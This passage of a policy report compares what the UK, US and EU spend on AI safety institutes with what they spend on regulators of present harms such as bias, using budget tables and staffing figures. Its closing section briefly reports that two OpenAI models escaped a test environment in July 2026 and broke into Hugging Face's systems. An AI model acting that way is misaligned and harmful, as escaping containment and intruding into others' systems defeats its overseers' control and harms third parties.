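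By that account, most of the institute's staff came from universities and AI companies. Hiring engineers from AI companies increases the number of specialists in government, but hiring lecturers may leave universities with fewer people to train the specialists that regulators will need later.

The institute could also have hired people who would otherwise have joined a regulator. Someone willing to leave an AI company for public service might have chosen Ofcom or the ICO if the institute had not offered more interesting work or better pay. Such people were in short supply, and DSIT listed failing to build enough skills, particularly digital ones, among the main risks to its work in 2025/26.

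Ofcom nevertheless hired around 60 AI experts, so competition from the institute did not prevent at least one regulator from building a team. The EHRC was leaving posts empty to save money, so the institute cannot have taken candidates for those posts. Competition would most affect regulators that were trying to fill vacancies on modest salaries. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many of their preferred candidates turned them down for the institute.

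### Officials' time and attention

The evidence is stronger that work on frontier AI competed for ministers' and officials' time. Mian told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the civil servants working on the G7's AI talks had also set up the Bletchley summit. He said the prime minister and technology secretary had given it "a massive amount of time".

He also said at the hearing that the department hoped to publish its response to the white paper consultation that year. The response, which contained the £10 million for regulators, did not appear until 6 February 2024. The summit might have delayed it, because both probably needed some of the same people. But the department also had to read the replies and agree a position with other ministries, which often delays government documents. The institute was also a separate project from the summit and could have existed without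 it.

Clark asked Mian which regulator was responsible for stopping deepfakes from disrupting elections, and whether it had the powers it needed. Mian named the Electoral Commission but could not say whether it did. He said the department was still considering the question, with a general election expected the following year. He also told the MPs that ministers did not plan an AI bill, because they had seen no evidence that regulators lacked powers. Clark replied that it would be better to check this than to assume it.

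By that time the taskforce had negotiated access to models and presented its first research at the summit, so the government's work on frontier AI was further ahead than its review of regulators' powers. Mian explained the investment by saying that the gap in British policy "has been on the safety side", whereas regulators could use existing law for most other problems. Ministers had decided in the white paper to rely on regulators, before they announced the taskforce's £100 million, so they might have been just as slow to review regulators' powers without the taskforce.

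### Who took over the work on bias

The clearest case of some work displacing other work happened inside the institute. On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced, in the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government also announced a new criminal misuse team and promised closer work with defence and intelligence bodies.

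Ministers denied that this was a real change. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on" (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said it had focused on security from the start.

They were right that security had been the larger part of the work. But bias had been in the institute's 2023 plan, and its researchers had presented work on bias and social harms at one of the summit's discussions. Clifford cited that presentation to rebut reports that the summit had excluded the subject. So the government did drop part of the institute's work in 2025, even if it was a small part. Dropping free speech probably made less difference, because the institute had never been responsible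 for deciding what people could say online.

Kyle said his department dealt with bias elsewhere. One of his two examples was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems. The ethics centre had launched it in October 2023 with up to £400,000, about 0.6% of the institute's allocation for 2025/26. The EHRC and the ICO helped with the competition, but it did not pay for investigations.

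His other example was AI assurance, meaning services that check whether an AI system works as its supplier claims. An assurance company might test a recruitment tool and find that it ranks women below equally qualified men. Such tests could prevent a good deal of discrimination if employers buy them and act on the results, but employers who don't want to know can choose not to buy them.

Neither example replaced the institute's ability to examine new models before public release, which it had through agreements with developers. A university or small company that won money from the competition would not have had the same access. The work most likely to have been lost was therefore government testing of the most advanced models for bias before release. Regulators can still act against an employer or public body that uses a biased system, but usually after it is in use.

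Kyle's statement did not transfer any money to the EHRC or the ICO when the institute stopped working on bias. He also did not say that narrowing the remit would save money, and the institute's new criminal misuse team would have needed staff. The institute probably used the researchers' time for security work instead. The amount of bias work lost depends on how many people had been doing it, and neither announcement gives that number. Kyle's answer is also out of date, because in July 2026 ministers broke up the department he was describing.

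### The supercomputer that ministers shelved

Large computing projects competed more directly with the institute for money than regulators did, because they also needed capital from the research budget. In August 2024, a month after Labour took office, ministers shelved £1.3 billion of the previous government's computing plans. Of this, £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without setting it aside. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

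The institute probably didn't keep its funding at the expense of public computing. The computing projects needed £1.3 billion, which was 13 times the institute's entire first commitment, and by August 2024 the institute was already 16 months into the two years that this commitment covered. Closing it would have saved only a small fraction of the £1.3 billion.

When research money was short, ministers kept a small organisation that already had staff and agreements with AI companies, and shelved expensive machines not yet built. This may mean that they valued the institute's work more highly, or just that it was cheaper to keep. Regulators did not receive the £1.3 billion either. If the earlier government had never set the money aside, as ministers said, there was nothing to pass on.

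Less than a year later, ministers restored much of the money. In the June 2025 spending review, they promised up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh supercomputer, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They also funded a large expansion of the AI Research Resource. Researchers waiting for the Edinburgh machine lost time, but keeping the institute did not permanently stop the government from funding public computing.

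### What would have happened without the institute

Nobody can observe how ministers would have spent the money if they had never set up the institute. They might have funded more university research or computing, borrowed less, or given regulators a larger grant. Published accounts can show only where a department's money went.

Internal government papers from early 2023 could help answer this question. If they showed that the science department had asked the Treasury for £50 million for regulators and that ministers had chosen to fund the taskforce instead, that would be strong evidence that regulators had lost out. A list of postponed research projects would suggest that universities had. Governments rarely publish such advice soon after a decision, and even these papers might not settle the question, because officials often ask for more than they expect to get.

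Without such papers, the best guide to what the money would otherwise have funded is the type of money it was. The institute's funding was mostly for research and came from a department whose largest programmes were also for research, so the most likely alternative was a little more spending on science or computing. A larger grant for the EHRC seems much less likely, because ministers would have had to convert the money to day-to-day spending, move it to another department and end a freeze that had lasted more than ten years.

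## How does the comparison look in the United States?

The American institute has a much smaller budget than the British one, and the gap is even larger with the regulators that deal with present harms. Congress has let the institute spend up to $10 million a year (roughly £7.5 million), while the UK institute's allocation for 2025/26 was £66 million. Before the 2025 cuts, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) each had over 40 times the American institute's $10 million.

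The institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is still part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose laboratories work on subjects including precise measurement, fire safety and cyber security. NIST funds CAISI from its research budget, so CAISI competes for money most directly with other NIST research.

### What the institute asked for and what it got

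The president proposes a budget each year, but Congress decides it. American financial years start in October and are named after the year in which they end, so financial year 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.

Members of Congress made the first requests. In January 2024, four senators from both parties asked for $10 million to set up the institute (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). Six members of the House sent a letter in February asking for an "additional $10 million" (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). Congress granted up to $10 million in March.

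The Biden administration proposed raising NIST's AI research funding by $48 million for 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. The increase would have paid for testing methods, technical guidance and standards as well as the AI safety institute. Congress instead passed a stopgap law that kept most agencies at about their 2024 funding level for the whole year.

For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and "up to" $10 million of it through CAISI, in a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Because the $10 million was a maximum, NIST could have given CAISI much less and still complied. In *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, Cummings (2026) mistakenly credited CAISI with the whole $55 million, more than five times that maximum.

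In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the Trump administration then asked to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $27 million. The $11 million figure is slightly higher than the $10 million in Congress's statement.

| Financial year | Requested | Granted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million, by members of Congress | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $48 million more for all NIST's AI research | No new amount; about $10 million if the 2024 level continued |
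| 2026 | A $150 million cut to NIST research as a whole | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $27 million | Undecided in early December 2026 |

In a later presentation, NIST's budget officials put the 2027 request at $28 million. They seem to have added about $1 million that the submission had set aside for inflation across the whole AI programme.

Even $27 million would be about a third of the UK institute's £60 million for 2026/27. In the first year, about $5 million of the $16 million increase would go on pay and benefits for 34 new posts, which NIST expected to fill gradually. Most of the rest would go on research contracts, other services and equipment. The best-paid scientists in the new posts would earn about $169,000, far less than leading AI companies offer. With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to twelve by 2029. Without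 it, NIST expected to publish four, rising to five.

In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a spending law each year.

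Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which would have given the centre more than the UK institute's £60 million. He withdrew the amendment after conceding that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the argument to endanger the bill.

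Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December, so the $27 million was still only a request. Temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

### The 2023 letter about research grants

Congress's first dispute over the institute concerned how it would award money. On 14 December 2023, six weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI, the leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST's director. They asked for details of the institute's funding methods and oversight, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023). The signers were Republican chairman Frank Lucas, senior Democrat Zoe Lofgren and four subcommittee leaders, two from each party (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee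 Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023).

They were concerned partly about the quality of the research. COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* summarises their view that researchers in the field often cited one another's findings without rigorous criticism and disagreed about what AI safety covered. The letter cited, as an example, a report on AI and biological weapons by RAND, a research organisation, that had not gone through academic peer review.

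They also had reason to worry about the grants because NIST had told committee staff on 2 November that it meant to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition or public notice, according to a spokeswoman for Lucas. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting on 17 November or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. If NIST had gone ahead, other researchers, including those who study bias, would have had no chance to apply.

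In a brief public answer, NIST spokesperson Jennifer Huergo confirmed that the agency had the letter and said it "will respond through the appropriate channels", according to an article republished by AIPressRoom. On 19 December NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models. The request made NIST's work more open, but it did not address the two grants and may have been unrelated to the letter.

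Lofgren, Obernolte and Haley Stevens signed the letter, and ten weeks later all three asked for the additional $10 million, so the letter was not an attempt to deny the institute funding.

### How much larger the regulators are

The FTC protects consumers and competition, the EEOC enforces employment discrimination law, and the CFPB supervises lenders and other financial companies. The figures below are rounded and predate most of the 2025 cuts.

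| Regulator | Yearly funding | Staff | Examples of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | About $425 million | About 1,300 | Banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, after its system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves |
| EEOC | About $455 million | About 2,200 | Won $365,000 from a tutoring company whose software rejected older applicants |
| CFPB | Up to about $820 million | About 1,700 | Told lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when an algorithm made the decision |

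NIST's entire AI programme, which includes CAISI, had the equivalent of 67 full-time staff in 2025. The EEOC had more than 30 times as many people.

As in Britain, most of the regulators' money pays for work unrelated to AI, and their budgets do not show AI spending separately. After a 2025 law cut the CFPB's maximum funding to about $445 million, the three regulators could still draw on roughly $1.3 billion between them, so spending just 0.75% of it on AI would match CAISI's $10 million. At 3%, the share assumed earlier for British regulators, they would spend about $40 million, four times CAISI's budget. If CAISI received the requested $27 million, the regulators would still outspend it if more than about 2% of their budgets went to AI.

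Britain's ratio of 10 to 1 in the institute's favour does not recur in the United States, mainly because Congress gave the American institute so little, but also because the three regulators are large. Congress also created no counterpart to Britain's £10 million fund for regulators' AI skills, so Americans had no pair of announcements to compare.

This may be why the British complaint has no prominent American equivalent. The lawmakers who discussed the institute's budget mostly said it was too small, and none of them argued that its money should have gone to the FTC or the EEOC. American supporters of stronger enforcement could still object to cuts at the regulators, but they had little reason to blame a $10 million institute.

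### Was the money added to NIST's budget or taken from it?

Most of the institute's funding came from a research budget that was not growing. NIST's laboratories received $857.2 million in both 2024 and 2025, according to *NIST Budget Update*, a March presentation by two agency officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026). With $10 million still going to the institute in 2025, the laboratories had the same cash as before for everything else, and inflation reduced what that cash could buy.

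NIST's own laboratories got less money in 2026, although the overall budget looks like a large increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee announced that Congress had rejected a $150 million cut to NIST research and was providing $1.25 billion. About $405 million of that was for projects chosen by individual members of Congress, and many of these projects were at universities and other outside organisations. Excluding those projects, the research budget fell by $13.3 million, to $843.9 million. Gates and Szakal wrote that NIST would protect its priorities, including AI, and spread the reduction over other areas.

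NIST's figures by programme show who gained and who lost.

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | $51.0 million | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Quantum science | $62.0 million | $90.0 million | $62.0 million |
| Biotechnology | $41.1 million | $57.4 million | $38.0 million |
| Cyber security and communications | $135.2 million | $135.2 million | $128.1 million |
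| Core measurement work | $388.8 million | $332.0 million | $284.7 million |
| Fire research, manufacturing and other laboratories | $179.1 million | $173.3 million | $143.3 million |

In 2026 NIST's core measurement work and other laboratories together lost $62.6 million, while AI gained $5 million and quantum science and biotechnology gained $44.3 million. Some displacement therefore occurred within NIST, but the AI programme accounts for only about 8% of the loss, and CAISI for less than that. The comparison also depends on how NIST sorted its older spending, because it introduced these programme categories with the 2027 request. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) describes how they replaced the previous three categories.

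The 2027 request would sharpen the trade-off. AI is the only programme in the agency that would get an increase beyond inflation, and the whole increase, $16.1 million, would go to CAISI. Nine other lines in the research budget would lose a total of $145.1 million. The administration could have made those cuts 11% smaller by dropping the CAISI increase and keeping the total the same.

NIST planned to make these savings without cutting jobs in its laboratories. In quantum science, for example, $12.3 million of the $29.5 million cut would come from grants, and most of the rest from contracts, supplies and equipment. Universities and other outside researchers would therefore bear much of the cut.

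Congress had not accepted this plan. The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is slightly less than even the president requested. The Senate bill would provide $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Any increase for CAISI would displace more of NIST's other work under the House bill, because it would have to come from a smaller research budget.

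In 2025 NIST's AI programme committed $38.2 million of the $51 million Congress had given it, and carried money into the next year. Like the EHRC's underspend, this weakens the case that a lack of funds alone held the work back. However, hiring restrictions and a late budget can also leave an agency with money it has no time to spend.

### What happened to the work on bias and facial recognition

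NIST was studying present harms well before it had a safety institute. In 2019 it published tests of facial recognition algorithms, many of which produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. In January 2023 it issued the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that helps organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems, including harmful bias.

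That work stayed largely separate from the institute. NIST (2026) lists CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, which runs the facial recognition tests, as two different AI programmes. CAISI's five aims are mostly about spreading American AI, keeping it secure and following competition with China. None mentions discrimination.

The budget gives little sign that the centre took money from NIST's other AI work. If the institute had about $10 million in 2025, about $41 million was left for the rest of the AI programme. That remainder was about $45 million in 2026 and would be $46 million under the 2027 request, roughly keeping up with inflation. The bias research may still have lost money, because NIST could have moved funds between AI projects without changing the total.

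Politics explains the changes to this work better than the institute's budget does. In March 2025 NIST dropped references to AI fairness from an agreement with the institute's outside research partners. The White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the risk framework. The administration objected to the content and did not need the changes to pay for CAISI, since rewriting the framework would save almost nothing. Its 2027 budget request would also fund the centre to promote frontier AI that "protects free speech and American values".

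The facial recognition tests continued. Companies still had a reason to submit their algorithms, because a good result helps them sell to governments, and American security agencies use the technology themselves.

### Why the regulators' budgets fell

The CFPB suffered most. In April 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 staff, and opponents challenged the layoffs in court. It gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, rather than from the yearly budget, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Closing CAISI would not have reversed any of this, because the centre's $10 million came from taxes through a separate process.

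The administration proposed smaller cuts for the other two agencies in 2026. It asked for about $384 million for the FTC, around 10% less, and planned to shrink its staff to about 1,100. It asked for about $435 million for the EEOC, around 4% less. Congress funds the FTC and NIST through different bills, so the FTC and the centre do not compete for the same pool of money.

The EEOC is the best candidate for a direct trade-off with CAISI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists it among the bodies funded by the same bill as NIST, and the bill has an overall limit. An extra dollar for CAISI could therefore, in principle, mean a dollar less for the EEOC. Such a direct trade-off was never possible between the British institute and the EHRC.

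But the institute's funding cannot explain why the administration wanted the EEOC to have $20 million less in 2026. The institute had been getting up to $10 million since 2024, and Congress's 2026 statement gave it no increase.

The 2027 request would increase funding for the centre and cut funding for the group of agencies that includes the EEOC. *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations* (James, 2026) puts that cut at $487 million, or 40.2%. The figure is a poor guide to the EEOC's own funding, because the group also includes the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal help for poor Americans and has a larger budget than the EEOC. The administration's 2026 request had already proposed closing the corporation. *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for CJS* (James, 2025) gives figures that imply a cut of about $530 million to the group that year, close to the corporation's whole budget.

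CAISI would not be the main beneficiary either. Its extra $16 million equals about 3% of the cut to the group. Under the same request, the Department of Justice would get another $4.8 billion, 300 times CAISI's increase. The science agencies, mainly NASA and the National Science Foundation, would lose $10.4 billion, which is too much to attribute to CAISI, a centre smaller than many university departments.

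The same general policy also hurt NIST. NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) contains a request for $831.9 million, about $628 million less than the agency's 2024 budget. The next year the administration proposed giving NIST $853.9 million and closing a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers. Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026) described a wider shift away from cyber security, standards and tax enforcement. Congress refused most of the 2026 cuts, but NIST's research account still fell from 2,675 authorised posts in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. Many of the lost posts were probably vacant already, since the account paid for the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time staff in 2025.

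General budget cutting explains much of what happened at NIST and the science agencies, while opposition to regulation explains more of what happened at the CFPB and the EEOC. In January 2025 the president removed two EEOC commissioners, which left the agency without enough members to make some major decisions until October. In April he directed federal agencies by executive order to give low priority to disparate-impact (indirect discrimination) cases. In September the EEOC told its staff to close most of its remaining disparate-impact complaints.

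These decisions affect AI directly, because recruitment software is more likely to discriminate indirectly, for example by favouring an unbroken work history, than to follow an instruction to reject women or black applicants. Even with a full budget and a good data scientist, an EEOC investigator would have little chance of pursuing an indirect discrimination case if the agency had decided not to bring such cases.

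## How does the comparison look in the European Union?

The European Union's AI Office both tests general-purpose AI models and enforces the AI Act's rules for them, so its funding counts partly as safety institute funding and partly as regulator funding. National authorities in the 27 member states police most other uses of AI, such as recruitment software.

The European Commission set up the AI Office inside its digital department. Under its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the office develops tests for the largest models, watches for unforeseen risks and investigates companies that may have broken the rules. It also has to help European businesses develop and use AI.

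The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Three weeks later the office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

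### What the AI Office has to spend

The founding decision splits the office's costs between three budgets. The digital department's staff budget pays for permanent officials. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology, pays for contract staff from its administrative budget and for operations from its AI budget. Finding the yearly total means adding all three, which makes the office's spending harder to follow than the British institute's allocation.

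The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, put the EU AI Office's initial funding at €46.5 million (about £40 million), compared with £100 million for the British AI safety institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The €46.5 million is a headline figure with no breakdown by year, and the office has wider duties than the institute. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* lists six units, one of which deals with AI safety. The others cover regulation and compliance, robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for social good.

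Staff costs give a rough idea of the scale of yearly spending. In the financial statement for its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that 48 contract staff and seconded experts would cost about €4.9 million for a full year, or €101,000 each, and five permanent officials €940,000, or €188,000 each. At those rates, the office's staff of about 140 would cost between €14 million and €26 million a year, or roughly £12 million to £23 million. The 40 or so who work on model safety would cost €4 million to €7.5 million.

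The British institute's £60 million also covers computing, contracts and research grants, so it is not directly comparable with these staff costs. Some of the EU's testing money may come from another budget, because the founding decision requires the office to work on model testing with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a separate Commission body. Even so, the EU probably spends much less than Britain on studying frontier AI.

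### How many people work there

The Commission took much longer to fill the office than it had planned. Euronews (2024) described an early plan to recruit 80 people from outside the Commission and transfer 20 from within it. By May the plan had grown to more than 140 staff, who would be in place when the office opened in June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). About six months after the opening, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the office was "massively understaffed". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, gave the latest official count in a reply to a Polish member of the Parliament, which appears in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

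| Date | Whole office | Safety or enforcement staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (plan) | About 100 | Not given | Euronews |
| May 2024 (plan) | More than 140 | Not given | Law Society of Ireland |
| Around December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Not given | data.europa.eu |
| 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| 2026, before August | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |

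The office therefore took about two years to reach the size the Commission had expected on opening day. In August 2026 it began recruiting 40 more contract staff. The trade site Forkast said this would bring the total to about 165, but that figure seems to start from the 2025 count of 125. Starting from the later count of 140, the total would be about 180.

Counts of the safety staff differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 in late July, below Virkkunen's "over 40". Some people may have left, or the figures may cover slightly different groups. Neither figure covers all of the EU's enforcement staff, because the regulation and compliance unit and the national authorities also work on enforcement.

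Voss wrote that Britain had "five times the capacity of the EU for AI oversight". He got this figure by comparing all of the about 150 people at the British institute with the 30 at the AI Office who worked on the AI Act. Comparing total staff would have given a ratio of less than 2 to 1, though many of the AI Office's staff were promoting AI rather than overseeing it. By 2026 the British institute had more than 100 technical staff and the AI Office's safety unit had just over 40 people, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1.

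A larger budget might not have closed this gap quickly. The Transformer article describes an office that struggled to recruit, although the safety unit attracted some leading researchers, including Jan Brauner from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Contract posts costing the Commission about €101,000 a year are unlikely to match what leading AI companies offer the same people.

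### The Commission redeployed the money

The Commission was more open than British ministers about where the money came from. It told Euronews that the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027 included no extra money for the office. Under the founding decision, officials would come from elsewhere in the digital department, and the Commission would pay contract staff with money redeployed from Digital Europe's administrative budget.

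In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving the AI Office more work, at an estimated cost of €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. Most of the 2026 money would come from the administrative budget of Digital Europe, an EU funding programme, and most of the 2027 money from the programme's AI budget. The totals include €500,000 a year that Digital Europe had already set aside for the office.

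These documents are good evidence that funding the AI Office displaced other Digital Europe spending, since the same money cannot pay for both, but they do not identify the projects that lost money. Digital Europe has over €8 billion for the seven years, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission announces €1.3-billion allocation for strategic technologies*, so the office's initial €46.5 million is about 0.6% of the programme. The Commission could have covered that with money that slow projects had not spent, without cancelling anything.

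Larger transfers could affect work that protects people from present harms. The European Commission's *Commission makes €63.2 million available to support AI innovation in health* (2026) describes the kind of project that Digital Europe supports, including €24.4 million for digital health services and €9 million for AI that screens medical images for signs of cancer and heart disease. Some of the rest was for online safety, including the protection of children. The €6.3 million that the Commission planned to move in 2027 is about a tenth of that funding round, though there is no sign that the Commission intended to take it from those projects.

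Member states fund national data protection and equality authorities, so the redeployment did not take money from them. The closest equivalent to a regulator that might have lost out is the team in the same digital department that enforces the EU's rules for online platforms. Euronews reported in 2024 that this team was recruiting at the same time as the AI Office and was due to have more than 100 full-time staff. Both needed people who understood technology and could investigate large companies, so they may have competed for some of the same candidates.

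The 2025 plan would also have displaced work inside the AI Office. The Commission wanted 53 people for the new tasks, including 15 from existing staff. It acknowledged in the same document that those staff were already fully occupied with implementing the AI Act, so some of that work would have had to be delayed or passed to colleagues.

### National authorities started late

The AI Office's budget covers only part of the cost of enforcing the AI Act. Each member state has to fund its own authorities to enforce most of the other rules, and had until 2 August 2025 to name them. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact for enforcement, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

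The count may understate progress, because some governments may have chosen their authorities without completing the notification, and others may have completed it since March. But a notification does not prove that an authority has staff. The Parliament and the member states still cited the late creation of national authorities as a problem when they amended the Act in July 2026.

Governments that moved earlier chose different arrangements. Spain created a new agency for AI supervision in 2023, with an initial budget of €5 million. The Netherlands placed its coordinator for the oversight of algorithms inside the data protection authority, with a budget of €1 million in 2023 that was planned to reach €3.6 million by 2026. In September 2025, Ireland named 15 existing bodies to supervise AI, so its AI work is spread across budgets that mostly pay for other things.

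These figures show what governments planned and don't rank the countries. Spain had to use its money to set up a new organisation, whereas the Dutch coordinator could use an existing authority's offices and lawyers. Ireland may already have inspectors who know medical devices or banking, but each of its 15 bodies needs someone who also understands AI.

Data protection authorities often have to deal with AI whether or not their government has given them a role under the AI Act, because many AI systems use personal data. For a study published in June 2024, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 people from these authorities in all 27 member states. Many said they had too few staff and too little money for their workload. Complaints took up so much time that some authorities struggled to start investigations of their own, and several found it hard to recruit technical specialists.

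This matters for AI in particular because people often do not know that software has made a decision about them. An authority that only answers complaints will miss many of those cases. The study relied on what the authorities' own staff said, who had an interest in larger budgets. However, the Commission's review of the EU's data protection law, published a month later, similarly found that most authorities had gained staff and money since 2020 but still considered themselves short of people.

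Some national regulators are nevertheless large compared with the AI Office. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises many of the biggest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Dublin, had a budget of about €28 million in 2024. That is slightly more than the highest estimate above for the AI Office's current staff costs. Only a small part of this budget is likely to be spent on AI, as with British regulators.

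### What the 2026 amendment changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed much of the work of national authorities but kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The postponed duties concern high-risk systems, which the Act defines as those that could seriously affect people's safety or rights. Suppliers of these systems will have to check their data, keep records and ensure that a human can oversee the system.

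| Area of work | Main enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| AI products built by the developer of the underlying model, with exceptions | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| AI that is, or is part of, a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | Mostly national authorities | 2 December 2027, 16 months late |
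| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | National authorities | 2 August 2028, a year late |

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, said they delayed the rules because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready and many countries had not set up their authorities in time. The delay gives governments more time to hire, but it also lets finance ministries put off paying for inspectors until late 2027. Until then, people affected by present harms, such as a biased recruitment tool, have to rely mainly on older laws and on the authorities that were already short of staff.

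The amendment also moved some work from national authorities to Brussels. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI product whose supplier also developed the underlying model. For example, it would deal with a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, while a national authority would usually deal with a recruitment tool that another company builds on the same model. Exceptions include medical devices and systems used by police, border authorities or banks. The new responsibilities began on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws.

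This gave the office a larger role in dealing with present harms. From 2 December 2026, the amendment bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a developer's own chatbot produces such images because it lacks reasonable safeguards, the AI Office enforces the ban. The office therefore needs staff who can investigate a consumer product as well as researchers who can test a model for dangerous capabilities.

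The Commission argued in 2025 that this would save money elsewhere. Member states had found it hard to hire specialists, and a central team could examine a model together with the products built on it. But the saving may be modest, because national authorities still have to help the office with inspections in their countries. They can also ask the office to investigate a company, and it has up to four months to tell them whether it will act.

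### The promise of "adequate resources"

The amended Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" but gives no sum or number of posts. The 53 posts come from the Commission's proposal, and the Parliament and Council changed the office's new duties before adopting them, so it could now need a different number. They also made the entitlement subject to the yearly budget procedure and to the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028.

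In the preamble to the amendment, the Parliament and Council asked for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise. But 48 of the 53 posts in the Commission's plan, including all 38 additional ones, were for contract staff and seconded experts. The 40 posts that the office advertised in August were also for contract staff. Contracts let the Commission hire quickly, but specialists who leave when their contracts end will take their knowledge of the models with them.

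The office can recover some of its costs from companies. When it finds that an AI product it supervises breaks the rules, it can charge the company the full cost of its work on the case, including staff. It can also collect fees for checking certain high-risk products before they go on sale. This income could reduce the burden on Digital Europe over time, but it won't pay for the first investigators, because the office has to employ them before it can prove that anyone has broken the rules.

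### What critics and the Commission say

After Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, Virkkunen answered a parliamentary question about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She stressed the size of the AI Office and said most of its safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cyber security. She added that the EU's cyber security agency provides support, and that companies would have to answer the office's requests once its powers took effect in August.

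In an open letter, eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' Czech article *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Based on the Commission's own costs per post, the extra 124 people would require between €12.5 million and €23 million a year, or 1% to 2% of Digital Europe's average annual spending. AI Founders expects a team of 36 to mostly react to complaints rather than check companies systematically.

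The office faced a difficult case before its powers took effect. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Voss later said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.

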